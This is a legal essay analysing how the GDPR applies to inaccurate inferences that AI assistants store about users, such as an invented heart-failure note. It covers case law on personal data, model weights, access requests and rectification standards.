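Their diagnosis fits other notes better. ChatGPT recorded that one participant in Dash and colleagues' study had a fear of failure, and no test would settle whether that is true. The company uses its estimate of a user's age to decide who sees advertisements, so the estimate serves the company's purposes as well as the user's. In such cases, a user who challenges the inference could be disputing an opinion.

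### Data protection law is the wrong tool, or reaches too far

Some critics accept neither the call for enforcement nor the call for stronger rights over inferences. They otherwise have little in common, and some want more regulation.

One view is based on how language models work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the GDPR's accuracy rules suit "deterministic and record-based systems", in which someone can fix an error by finding the wrong entry and changing it. A language model composes each reply from probabilities and may have no such entry. The same question can produce a true answer one day and a false one the next, and a small change in wording can alter the result. Hamburg's data protection authority has similarly argued that a model's weights contain no personal data.

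*Beyond Accuracy* also objects that much harmful output is not false. A reply can mislead or manipulate someone without containing a factual error, and a rule about accuracy does not cover such replies. The paper warns that the GDPR may encourage developers to concentrate on factual mistakes and neglect everything else. It considers the principle of fairness as an alternative but finds it too vague to regulate with.

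This argument is serious for model weights and for replies that nobody stores, but much weaker for memories. When an assistant saves "User has heart failure", it turns a passing output into a record that persists until someone changes it and that the system can retrieve months later. The GDPR was designed for such records. A profile that the system keeps rewriting lies between a record and a fresh reply, but at any moment it too has a text that someone can read and correct.

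In *The Law of Everything* (2018), the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova argued that the definition of personal data has become so broad that it may soon include almost all information. Under European case law, information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. Her example was a street in Eindhoven where sensors recorded crowds, noise and weather so that the city could predict and influence how people behaved. Even the rainfall readings could plausibly be personal data, because the city might use them to affect the people in the street. If everything is personal data, the GDPR's full set of duties applies to every use of information, and Purtova expected the system to become impossible to maintain.

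Purtova proposed that the law should eventually drop the distinction between personal and other data and adjust the level of protection to the situation. She opposed narrowing the definition of personal data because that would leave people unprotected, so her work offers little support to anyone who wants to exclude inferences. A note in Ana's account clearly falls within the definition, since it is a statement about her health, in a file about her, which the company uses to decide what to tell her. Purtova's worry is more relevant to the other people users often mention, such as neighbours, colleagues and former partners, because the assistant may draw conclusions about them as well. If each of them has full rights against the company, it would owe duties to a great many people it has no practical way of contacting.

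In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove criticises laws that give extra protection to listed categories of data, such as health and religion. He considers the lists arbitrary and their boundaries blurred. Inference makes the problem worse, because an algorithm can work out sensitive facts from shopping habits or place names, so nearly all data could count as sensitive. Solove concludes that nobody can tell how dangerous data are from the data alone. He thinks the law should consider what organisations do with data and set protections in proportion to the harm or risk.

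Ana's note illustrates his point. It does little harm as long as it only makes her recipes less salty, but it could cost her a good deal if an insurer obtained it. Wachter and Mittelstadt partly agree, since they also find the distinction between sensitive and other data increasingly hard to maintain. Some GDPR rules already depend on how data is used. For instance, whether data counts as accurate depends on the purpose it is used for.

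If the law relies on harm alone, someone has to notice the harm. Ana may never learn why the assistant keeps suggesting flat walks, and each piece of bad advice is too small to be worth a lawsuit. Duties that apply as soon as a company stores the note do not depend on her finding out. Other laws that deal with harm may not help either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that defamation claims over generated text have so far fared worse than data protection claims. Defamation generally requires that someone other than the victim receive the false statement, but an assistant may show its notes only to the user.

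Companies have more practical objections. According to Custers and Vrabec, businesses tend to favour narrow readings of users' rights. The conclusions a company draws from data can give it an edge over competitors, and it may fear that rivals could use disclosed inferences to work out how its software operates. Companies also worry about the cost of searching many internal systems for every inference about one person. In 2023 the American industry association TechNet opposed a broad right of access in Oregon's privacy bill. European law gives such arguments some support, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business.

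The secrecy argument is most convincing for scores that a formula produces, because someone who collected enough scores might reconstruct the formula. A sentence in plain English reveals little about the model that wrote it, and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude already let users read saved notes. Even for credit scores, an Advocate General advising the Court of Justice in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA thought that trade secrets could justify withholding the algorithm but not refusing to provide any information.

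OpenAI has also cited technical difficulty to users, and according to Global Relay, the taskforce observed that it suggests erasure to them when correction is not feasible. Erasure may be the best anyone can do with a model's weights, but with a stored note, it would only remove the false statement about Ana's father when a true one could replace it.

### Where the views part

The widest disagreement is over what counts as personal data. Those who want enforcement count any information that relates to a person as personal data, whether true or false. In *YS*, the Advocate General said that only information about facts could be personal data, and a few scholars would require the information to be verifiable. If that were the law, an invented attribute could fall outside the GDPR, and the user would have no rights over it to enforce.

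A second dispute concerns what accuracy means for a guess. *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* distinguishes factual accuracy from temporal accuracy, which means keeping data up to date, and says that the GDPR does not always require complete accuracy. This does not settle what a guess must match to be accurate. The Advocate General in *Nowak* thought that an examiner's comment was accurate if it recorded what the examiner believed, even if the belief was unjustified. Applied to an assistant, this would make almost every note accurate, since the note records whatever the model concluded. If "User has heart failure" is instead read as a statement about Ana, it is wrong. Companies could avoid part of the problem by storing what happened, such as "User asked for bands like Nirvana", which is true even if the user does not like Nirvana.

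Optimists about the law tend to assume that the user knows about the error, as John does in Custers and Vrabec's example. That is a fair assumption for a list of saved memories, but a doubtful one for a background profile if the company shows the user only a summary. For such profiles, Wachter and Mittelstadt's concerns about access matter more than their concerns about correction.

The views also differ on which stricter rules apply. If the ban on processing health data covers a false note that Ana is ill, she has a much stronger claim than she would over a false note about music. Solove would object that the law's protection again depended on the category of data instead of the consequences. Article 22 helps her only if advice about walks can count as a decision with significant effects.

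Finally, the three views differ on whether enforcement can work. Ireland's DPC became OpenAI's lead authority after the company set up there in February 2024, and noyb accuses the DPC in its complaint of "protection by inaction". Faster authorities could solve the problem under existing law if slowness is the cause. But if Wachter and Mittelstadt are right, courts would eventually read the rights narrowly even if an authority enforced them energetically.

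## Whether an invented attribute is the user's personal data

Ana's rights over the note "User has heart failure" depend on whether it is her personal data. The case law strongly supports treating a note stored in her account as personal data. The status of a conclusion the assistant never writes down is less certain, and European regulators openly disagree about whether model weights count as personal data.

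### What the definition requires

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", with no explicit requirement that the information be true. In a 2007 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party wrote that information need not be true or proven to count as personal data.

Most disputes concern the words "relating to". The Court of Justice treats information as relating to someone if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026), a law firm's guide to recent EDPB guidelines, calls this test "well-established".

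Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. Content is the simplest link, as when a blood test is about the patient. Information relates to a person through its purpose when someone uses it, or is likely to use it, to evaluate that person or treat them in a certain way. It relates to a person through its effect when its use is likely to affect their rights or interests, whatever the information is about. The steepness of a hill path on a map is nobody's personal data, but if an assistant stores "maximum gradient 3%" in Ana's account to choose her walks, the figure relates to her through its purpose.

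### An immigration file and an exam script

The Court's two main judgments on assessments of people seem to conflict. Both interpret the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR defines personal data in essentially the same way.

The Court of Justice's *YS and Others* (2014) concerned the "minute", an internal document that Dutch immigration officers wrote about each application for a residence permit. It contained the applicant's name, date of birth, nationality, ethnicity, religion and statements. It also contained a legal analysis, sometimes several pages long, that might discuss whether the applicant was credible. Applicants could get the minute on request until July 2009, when the minister ended the practice, partly because of the workload and partly because officers had begun to record their discussions less often. One applicant who had been refused a permit and two who had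 received permits without reasons asked for their minutes under data protection law.

The Court held that the facts about the applicants were personal data, even where they appeared in the legal analysis, but that the analysis itself was not. At most, the analysis was information about how the authority had assessed the law and applied it to the applicant's situation. The Greek government and the European Commission had argued that an analysis of a particular person's circumstances relates to that person. The Court disagreed, partly because an applicant cannot check a legal analysis and have it corrected, as they could a date of birth. Access to the analysis would therefore serve open government rather than privacy.

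A company might use this to argue that "User has heart failure" only records how its model processed a message. But the note is much more like the applicant's date of birth than the legal analysis, because it makes a factual claim about a person that she can check. The legal analysis is more like the working notes that many models write before they answer. In those notes, an assistant might reason that Ana has heart failure, that people with heart failure should avoid steep climbs, and that a river path would therefore suit her. Under *YS*, this reasoning might not be personal data, but the statement that Ana has heart failure would still be her personal data.

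After failing an exam in 2009, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent some documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish Data Protection Commissioner declined to investigate his complaint. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data.

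The Court wrote that "any information" includes subjective information "in the form of opinions and assessments", provided that it relates to the person. The examiner's comments met all three parts of the test. Their content was an assessment of Nowak's performance, their purpose was to record that assessment, and they could affect his chances of entering the profession. They also related to the examiner, because the same information can be personal data about several people.

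The Commissioner and the Irish government objected that candidates would then have rights of access and rectification over their scripts. The Court had reasoned from such consequences in *YS*, but in *Nowak* it held that they could not affect whether information is personal data. It pointed out that if the comments were not personal data, they would also be exempt from the rules on data quality, the requirement for a legal basis and the regulator's supervision. This supports Custers and Vrabec's argument that inaccurate data must be personal data.

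The Court's example of mixed-up exam scripts resembles a case of an invented attribute. Nowak could have the mistake corrected only if another candidate's answers counted as data relating to him once they were attributed to him. Ana's assistant made a similar mistake when it attributed her father's illness to her.

*Nowak* did not overrule *YS*, and the Court cited it as a contrasting case. Two years later, Wachter and Mittelstadt called the legal status of inferences "heavily disputed" and found contradictions within and between the positions of the Court and the Working Party. The judgments can be reconciled if *YS* excludes from personal data the application of legal rules to someone's case, while *Nowak* includes an evaluation of the person herself. That distinction is hard to apply because the Dutch officers also evaluated people when they considered their credibility. *Data Governance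 for Generative and Agentic AI* takes the broader view that an inference is personal data whenever it is about an identifiable person, even if that person supplied none of the information behind it. Both judgments lead to the same answer for a plain statement of fact such as Ana's note.

### Comments from a failed bank's shareholders

The Court returned to the definition in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). In 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB separated the comments from the names and gave each comment a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could link to a person. It then sent 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, the consultancy that had valued the bank.

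Several participants complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. The General Court annulled his decision in 2023, but on 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court of Justice interprets that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

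The General Court had criticised the EDPS for not examining the content, purpose and effect of the comments. According to the Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), personal opinions need no such examination to establish that they relate to their authors. As the expression of someone's thinking, they are "necessarily closely linked to that person". The judgment also confirmed that the three criteria are alternatives, so if the content of information links it to a person, nobody has to examine its purpose or effect.

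On the other main point, the Court rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data are always personal data as long as someone can link the codes to people. It held that the answer depends on who has the data. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, but they might not be for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify who wrote them in another way, such as by comparing the comments with other information. A method of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, money and work.

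Chiara (2025), in *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, calls the result a "Pyrrhic victory" for the EDPS. He also notes that the ruling is limited, because data become personal again if a company that cannot identify anyone passes them to one that can. The European Commission has since proposed adding its own version of this relative approach to the GDPR.

The ruling on identification makes little difference between Ana and the company that runs her assistant, because the company knows which account the note belongs to. It matters more when several companies are involved. If Ana uses an assistant in a supermarket's app, and the supermarket sends her messages to the model's developer under a random number, the developer might say that it holds no personal data.

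Burton describes the resulting difficulty in *Rethinking Personal Data*. If the user sent the developer an access request, the developer could not tell whether it held any data about her, and on the Court's reasoning it would not have to answer. Chiara suggests avoiding this problem for suppliers that act only as processors. Because a processor works on the controller's behalf, a court could assess identifiability from the controller's position. The Court of Justice did not decide this point because the EDPS raised it too late.

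Conversations are also harder to anonymise than the SRB's short comments. Over several months, Ana might mention her street, her employer and her father's hospital, and replacing her name with a random number would not hide any of these. The same applies to chats that Google disconnects from users' accounts before human reviewers see them. These remain personal data for Google if it could still work out who wrote them, from the text or in some other way.

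### A statement about Ana that nobody wrote

Ana cannot use the Court's shortcut for opinions, which links an opinion to the person who holds it. Neither a language model nor the company behind it is a natural person, so the note has no author to whom the Court's reasoning could link it.

Advocate General Spielmann, who advised the Court in *EDPS v SRB*, had made the related point that an opinion cannot be presumed to relate to the person it is about, so the test of content, purpose or effect still has to be applied for that person. The judgment is consistent with this. The Court observed that in *Nowak* it had used the full test to link the examiner's comments to the candidate, whereas the comments related to the examiner because they expressed his opinion.

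A company could fairly use the Advocate General's point to argue that some of the notes its assistant stores in an account are not the user's personal data. If the assistant saved "Low-salt bread goes stale quickly" after a chat with Ana, the sentence would be about bread, and it would relate to her only if its purpose or effect linked it to her. "User has heart failure" passes the test on its content alone. It does not matter that no human wrote the note, because the test does not depend on who or what produced the information.

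If the assistant records "User distrusts doctors", although Ana has never said anything of the kind, the note is still her personal data because it is a claim about her. Burton takes *EDPS v SRB* to mean that opinions are always personal data. The Court's reason for that rule does not apply here because, although the note looks like one of Ana's opinions, it does not express her thinking or anyone else's.

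An invented note can also be about someone other than the user. If the assistant wrongly recorded that Ana's neighbour drinks too much, the note would be the neighbour's personal data as long as someone could identify him. If Ana had said it herself, her remark would relate to both of them, just as the examiner's comments related to both Nowak and the examiner.

### Memories, profiles and replies

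**A saved memory** is the clearest case. Ana's note contains a claim about her health, the company keeps it to adapt the assistant's answers to her, and it affects the advice she gets. That effect may be too slight to touch her "rights and interests", the phrase used in *Nowak*, but the note's content is enough to link it to her. The company can identify her through her account, and the Court said in *Nowak* that one organisation need not hold all the information required for identification.

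The same reasoning covers every line in a background profile, including those the company leaves out of the summary it shows Ana. Such systems may also turn notes into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that let software find text with a similar meaning. Although nobody could read Ana's supposed illness off such a list, its purpose links it to her if the company stores it under her account and uses it to decide which notes the assistant retrieves for her.

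A profile can also depend on general patterns, such as a tendency for people who ask for low-salt recipes to have heart disease. The pattern is not Ana's personal data, even if her messages helped to reveal it. Once the system applies the pattern to her and concludes that she is ill, that conclusion is her personal data.

**A single reply** can be harder to classify than the saved note. If the assistant writes "With your heart condition, take the river path", that sentence is as clearly personal data as the note, and it stays in the chat history. If it writes only "Take the river path", the text is about a path but still relates to Ana through its purpose, because the system chose that route for her based on a note about her health.

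But the assistant might suggest flat walks in the original conversation about recipes, without having saved anything or mentioned her health. Any inference would then consist of intermediate numbers in the model's calculations, which the system normally discards once it has produced the reply. The GDPR does not require processing to last for any minimum time, so these numbers could in principle be personal data. But it would be hard to establish that they contain any information about her. Even the company might be unable to tell whether the model had treated her as ill or had simply ranked the river path first. The disputes in the three judgments were about documents or comments that people had written, so none of the judgments answers this question.

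### Model weights

If the company trains a model on Ana's conversations, her personal data may also be in the weights. In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority rejected this for large language models (LLMs) in general. It reasoned that training breaks text into fragments and keeps only the statistical relationships between them, so "no personal data is stored in LLMs". It concluded that merely storing a model is not processing and that users' rights "cannot relate to the model itself". *Adaptive Chunking* (2026), a computer science paper on splitting documents into passages for search, reproduces part of the discussion paper as an example.

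The thesis is narrow, because the authority accepted that the GDPR applies both when a company trains a model on personal data and when an assistant built on the model processes personal data. Even if the thesis is right, the GDPR still covers Ana's saved memory.

The EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) summarises the opinion as saying that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data, both from the weights and through ordinary queries, is insignificant for every person concerned. A company therefore has to assess each model individually. The Board listed attacks that a company could use as tests, but warned that passing them "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

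Later work has mostly sided with the Board. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the format of information does not affect whether it is personal data. It compares training to compressing a file, which makes the data smaller but preserves essential details, and cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. These estimates vary a hundredfold, so they support few conclusions about models in general. A figure for all the training data also does not show whether a model has memorised anything about Ana.

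*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) applies the Board's test to a practical case. It presents a method that stops a model from memorising identifying details during further training on health data. The paper concludes that the resulting model is still not anonymous, because it can reproduce personal data that the original model had absorbed.

The Hamburg thesis has a point that a model is very unlike a database. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) accepts this difference and asks whether the legal significance of memorised information changes when the model discloses it. If the law treated hidden and disclosed information differently, the weights might have legal significance for Ana only once the model produced something about her. This would avoid some of the practical problems with rights over weights, but it would mean waiting for the harm to happen. The Board's test depends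 on how likely extraction is, so it can apply before anyone has extracted anything.

After *EDPS v SRB*, the answer may also differ from one company to another. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July, data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The same weights might therefore be personal data for the developer, which has the training data and can examine the model without limit, but anonymous for a business customer that can only send the model questions. Public comments on the draft are due by 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

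The draft also contains a test that gives an odd result for invented attributes. According to Brännvall and colleagues, an inference shows that data relate to a person only if the inference relies on those data and could affect her rights and interests. An inference that someone could draw from general knowledge, or from data about the general population, does not qualify.

Under the guidelines, the company would check this by comparing a model trained on the original data with one trained on the same data without Ana's records. If both models are equally likely to state that Ana has heart failure, the statement comes from general patterns and does not show that the weights contain anything about her. If only the first model tends to make the statement, the statement relies on her records, perhaps because training associated her name with her father's illness.

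Many invented attributes would probably fall into the first group. A model's false statement about Ana can therefore be her personal data once it appears in a reply, even though the weights that produced it contain no personal data about her. Not every such statement proves that the model has stored something about the person.

Training a large model twice for each user would be too expensive, so researchers make the comparison indirectly. In a membership inference test, they examine how a model responds to a record and guess whether the record was in its training data. Brännvall and colleagues describe a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Among 1,000 training records, chance alone would produce about one flag, and a few more would not stand out. The test could therefore miss a leak that affects several people in every thousand, although the Board requires the risk to be insignificant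 for each person.

They also describe a company that finds no significant leakage before it releases a model and later receives an erasure request from one person. The test provides little information about that person, and if the company has deleted the original training data, it can no longer make the comparison. Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee by adding random noise during training to limit how far A(D) and A(D′) can differ, whoever attacks the model, but stronger protection makes the results less precise.

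### What a court would still have to decide

If Ana sued over the saved note or a line in her profile, a national court could rely on *Nowak* and would have little reason to refer the question to the Court of Justice. It might need to make a referral if she also asked for the model's reasoning, because it would have to decide how much of *YS* still applies after *Nowak*. If a supplier knew her only as a number, the case would raise the question about processors that *EDPS v SRB* left unresolved. For inferences the system never wrote down, the Court of Justice would have to decide whether a temporary step in a calculation can be information about a person.

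A case about weights should address whether a model relates to a person when nobody has extracted anything about her from it and nobody has shown that extraction is unlikely. The Board's approach places the risk of that uncertainty on the company, which must show that the model is anonymous, while Hamburg's places it on the user, who has no rights over the model however weak the tests were. The Board's opinion does not bind the Court. The best test case would come from someone whose true and obscure details a model had reproduced from its training data. Someone whose only complaint is that a model invented an illness for her would have a good claim about the reply but a poor one about the weights.

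## Whether a user can see and correct an inference

Ana cannot have the note "User has heart failure" corrected until she knows it exists. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice explained that people have a right of access partly so that they can check the data an organisation holds about them and, where necessary, have the data rectified or erased. Ana can usually find a saved memory without citing any law, but the company may show her only part of a background profile.

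### Access to what a company has inferred

Article 15 entitles Ana to a copy of her personal data, and its wording doesn't distinguish between what she typed and what the system concluded. Custers and Vrabec point to recital 63, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the GDPR's articles, which mentions a patient's access to diagnoses, examination results and doctors' assessments, all of which come from the doctor. The EDPB's guidelines on access go further. According to *Data subject rights in the era of AI* (Silva Gomes, 2025), the Board counts the results of algorithms, health assessments and personalisation as personal data. An employer must also show a job applicant the subjective comments that a recruiter wrote about her behaviour in an interview. An assistant's notes about its user resemble those comments in many ways.

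The copy a user receives must include all their personal data. *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024) cites *F.F.* to support the view that this includes data the company generated itself. In that case, an Austrian credit agency had answered F.F.'s request with a summary, and the Court held in 2023 that a copy means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. Even the older judgment in *YS*, which let authorities send a summary, required a full one. The summary of ChatGPT's background profile that users can open may leave out details. If Ana made a formal request about such a profile, the company should therefore give her the omitted details too, unless an exception applied.

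Exported data can be more informative than a settings page. Dash and colleagues studied exports in which a saved memory could be traced to the message that prompted it. With a file like that, Ana could see how the assistant came to attribute her father's illness to her. But the study is not evidence that exports now contain the full text of a background profile.

Ana may also have to ask before she learns anything specific. When a company collects data from a user, it has to tell her which categories of data it will infer, but not what it later concludes about her. People cannot correct a statement they have never heard of, which Häuselmann and Custers call "the awareness problem". In *Másdi* (2024), a case about Covid-19 immunity certificates, the Court held that the duty to inform people under Article 14 extends to data that a controller generates itself. That might help Ana, but the authority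 in that case had generated the data from information supplied by another body. Häuselmann and Custers doubt that the ruling covers conclusions drawn from a user's own messages, partly because it would be odd to treat a company's own AI system as an outside source. They advise people to rely on access requests.

A good request would be specific. Ana could ask for deleted notes that the company still stores, the parts of the profile missing from the summary, any estimate of her age or interests, and the source of each item. She could also ask who has received the data. Custers and Vrabec note that the company must then identify the specific recipients.

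Some companies will still refuse access to inferences, since trade secrets can limit it. Custers and Vrabec observe that companies largely decide for themselves how to balance access against trade secrets because there is hardly any case law. They add that courts might find a request disproportionate if it required very burdensome searches across internal systems. Häuselmann and Custers cite earlier empirical research in which companies often withheld inferred data as trade secrets even when people asked for it.

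The company has a month to answer Ana's request, and if the system keeps rewriting her profile, the copy she receives may be out of date within days. She might need to ask again, but repetition is one of the grounds on which Article 12(5) lets a company charge a fee or refuse.

### When a request is abusive

The Court considered this kind of refusal in *Brillen Rottler*, decided on 19 March 2026. A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of a family-run optician in Arnsberg, Germany, and thirteen days later asked for access to his data. The optician refused, citing reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters as evidence that he regularly signed up for newsletters, requested access and then claimed compensation. The man insisted that his request was legitimate and demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal.

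The Court held that even a first request can be "excessive", according to its press release *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered abusive* (2026). The company must prove abusive intention by showing that the person made the request to artificially create the conditions for a compensation claim, rather than to find out about the processing and check that it was lawful. Relevant circumstances include whether the person was obliged to provide the data, why they provided them, how soon the request followed, and how they behaved. A public record of many similar requests followed by claims can also count against them. The Court left the dispute itself for the Arnsberg court to decide.

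This should not trouble Ana, who has used her assistant for months and wants to know why it keeps sending her along the river. MediaLaws' *Can the right of access be abused?* argues that *Brillen Rottler* must be read with two earlier judgments. In *FT* (2023), the Court held that a patient could have a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2025), it held that a regulator could not reject a person's complaints as excessive just because there were many. Under current law, a user who asked for her profile every few months because the system had rewritten it would have a good defence if accused of abuse. The Commission has proposed wider grounds for refusal.

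Under *Brillen Rottler*, a user can also be entitled to compensation when a company breaches her right of access, for example by refusing her request without good reason. The damage can be losing control over her data or not knowing whether a company has processed it. She must prove that she actually suffered such damage, and she gets no compensation if her own conduct was its determining cause.

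### What makes data accurate

The GDPR gives users a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected but does not define accuracy. In *Nowak*, the EU Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the organisation collected the data. An exam is meant to find out what a candidate knows on the day, so a wrong answer is still accurate data about the candidate. If scripts are mixed up, the data is inaccurate because someone else's answers don't show what the candidate knows.

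A record can be accurate even if it contains a false sentence. If Ana told the assistant that the Danube flows through Lisbon, the stored chat would be an accurate record of her mistaken remark. But a note inferred from that remark, such as "User lives near the Danube", could be inaccurate because it makes a claim about Ana rather than recording what she said.

In *Deldits* (2025), the Court applied the same test to an official register. VP, an Iranian national, obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of transgender identity. Certificates from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology stated that VP was born female and had a male gender identity, but the asylum authority registered VP as female. In 2022 VP asked the authority to correct the entry. It refused because VP had not proved that gender reassignment surgery had taken place.

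According to the Court's press release *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), the authority had to correct the entry if it was inaccurate, and the Hungarian court had to judge its accuracy by the purpose of the register. If the authority collected the information to identify VP, the entry would appear to refer to VP's lived gender identity, not the one assigned at birth. Hungary could not limit the right to rectification on the ground that it had no legal procedure for recognising transgender identity. Article 8(2) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees this right, as the Court stressed in a passage reproduced by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025).

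Whether an entry in a register is accurate depends largely on what it is meant to record, and that can itself be in dispute. EU Law Analysis (2026) describes a later case before the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, in which a woman relied on *Deldits* to change the "sex" entry in the personal data and address register. She argued that the register records "sex" and not "sex at birth", so the entry should reflect the gender in which she lives.

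### What an assistant's memory is for

A company could try to define the purpose of its assistant's memory in its own favour. It might compare a stored note about the user to an examiner's comment in *Nowak* and argue that the memory only has to record what the model concluded.

The comparison is weak, though, because the institute appointed the examiner to judge the candidate and needed a record of the examiner's opinion. Nobody has appointed a language model to decide whether Ana is ill. The company stores the note so that later answers will suit her, and the note can do this only if it is true. OpenAI's system, for example, updates a note about a trip once the trip is over, which would be pointless if the memory were only a record of the model's past inferences. Ana's note is therefore inaccurate on the more natural view of its purpose.

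It is less clear how accurate such notes must be. Häuselmann and Custers distinguish "absolute" accuracy, which means matching reality, from "relative" accuracy, which depends on what the data are for. They prefer relative accuracy because it allows for context and because the Court's interpretation is binding. A streaming service can be wrong fairly often about which films someone will like, but a lender or an employer should meet a much higher standard.

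A general assistant is hard to place on this scale because the company cannot predict what a note will affect. The same note about Ana's heart could affect a recipe today, a walking route next month and a draft letter to an insurer after that. It would be reasonable to set the standard by the more serious uses the company can foresee, at least for notes about matters such as health or money.

### How much proof a company can demand

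In *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), the ruling in VP's case, the Court allowed the authority to ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence that may reasonably be required" to establish the inaccuracy. But a state may never, as an administrative practice, require proof of surgery. That requirement violates the essence of the rights to personal integrity and private life, and it was unnecessary in any case because a medical certificate could be enough. Member states can also restrict the right to rectification only through legislation, and the authority had none to support its demand.

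The Court was interpreting Article 16, which applies to private companies too, although a company could point out that the ruling is about gender identity in public registers. It would be strange if an assistant's maker could demand more proof than an asylum authority. Silva Gomes adds, drawing on the Advocate General's opinion in the case, that people need not show a particular interest in the correction or harm from the error. She also argues that companies should ask for as little evidence as they can and let people choose how to provide it, because Article 12 requires them to make it easier for people to exercise their rights. A request alone should be enough to correct a misspelt name, but a change to someone's legal identity may require documents.

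The company probably would not be entitled to a doctor's letter from Ana, because she would have to hand over real health data to remove a false statement about her health. The company also has better evidence in its own files, the message in which she wrote that her father has heart failure. Even if she has deleted that chat, the company's only source for her supposed illness was something she typed, so it would have trouble explaining why it trusted her words when it thought they reported an illness but distrusts them when she says she is well.

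Häuselmann and Custers point out that a person who enforces her right under Article 16 has to prove the inaccuracy, while under Article 5 the company has to prove that it complies with the accuracy principle. Ana might therefore do better to complain to a regulator that the company breached Article 5, as noyb has done over ChatGPT's replies. The company would then have to show which steps it took to keep its notes accurate.

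### False facts, judgements and probabilities

Häuselmann and Custers think the right to rectification fails for many inferences because people cannot prove that their corrections are accurate. They derive a "standard of objective verifiability" from several courts' decisions, under which a person must provide objective evidence that the data she wants recorded are accurate. The European Court of Human Rights referred to such evidence in a case about a Moldovan man's recorded ethnicity. Dutch courts require errors to be easily and objectively verifiable, and German courts compare data with objective reality. Häuselmann and Custers concede that these cases concerned matters such as a date of birth or the date a pupil left school, and that inferred data may differ.

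Ana can meet the standard because a doctor can confirm or rule out heart failure. The standard is harder to meet for notes on other subjects.

**Judgements about a person's inner life.** Häuselmann and Custers use the example of software that some companies sell to infer emotions from faces or voices. In one test of eight commercial face-reading systems, accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%. A person whom such a system labels angry may know that she was not, but her only evidence is her own subjective statement. Häuselmann and Custers conclude that she cannot meet the standard and that the company can refuse to correct the label. They call this "the objectivity problem". It would also affect the user whose ChatGPT memory recorded a fear of failure.

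This conclusion seems too strict. If only one person can know how she felt, her statement is the best evidence available, and *Deldits* requires only the evidence an organisation can reasonably expect from her. VP's gender identity was not visible from outside either, and the Court accepted that a psychiatric diagnosis could establish it. Regulators have been more cautious. Silva Gomes quotes draft EDPB guidelines from 2024 under which people must in principle show that data are "objectively incorrect or incomplete", and cannot use rectification to make an evaluation match their own opinion. The European Data Protection Supervisor was stricter in 2014, limiting correction to objective facts, although people could add a second opinion to a subjective assessment.

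Silva Gomes asks whether, under the Board's wording, someone who rejects a conclusion about their taste in music is correcting a fact or stating an opinion. Like Custers and Vrabec, she regards such preferences as facts, if rather subjective ones, and she thinks the Board should clarify the point.

An inference can also be a value judgement, such as "User is unreasonable". Häuselmann and Custers accept that nobody should be able to force another person to change an opinion, because this would interfere with freedom of expression. But they question whether a company can claim that freedom for a conclusion that a machine produced.

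Custers and Vrabec give the example of a company that estimates a person's chance of developing cancer within five years at 75%. The person cannot refute the figure now or after five years, because even if they stay healthy, they may have been in the other 25%. Testing the figure requires checking whether about three-quarters of a large group of people who received it fell ill, and the person has no access to their data. Häuselmann and Custers call this "the verifiability problem".

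The legal scholars Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove argue that a prediction is neither true nor false before the event, so the law should consider whether it is fair and whether it causes unwarranted harm. Häuselmann and Custers reply that accuracy under the GDPR varies with the purpose for which data is used, so it is not a matter of true or false. They think the main problem is that nobody has worked out what accuracy requires. Their reply keeps predictions subject to the GDPR's accuracy requirement, but it leaves open how often a company's predictions may fail.

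Companies can also use statistics to defend statements about the present. Suppose a method for inferring musical taste is right 95% of the time. Custers and Vrabec say it is unclear who should prevail if a listener calls the result factually wrong and the company calls it statistically correct. The method would still be wrong about roughly 50 of every 1,000 users. The strength of the company's defence depends largely on how it records the result. "95% likely to enjoy jazz" can be a sound estimate for someone who hates jazz, but "User enjoys jazz" is a false statement about her. The published examples of assistants' memories are mostly plain statements, such as "User likes Nirvana", and a company that stores such statements loses most of the statistical defence.

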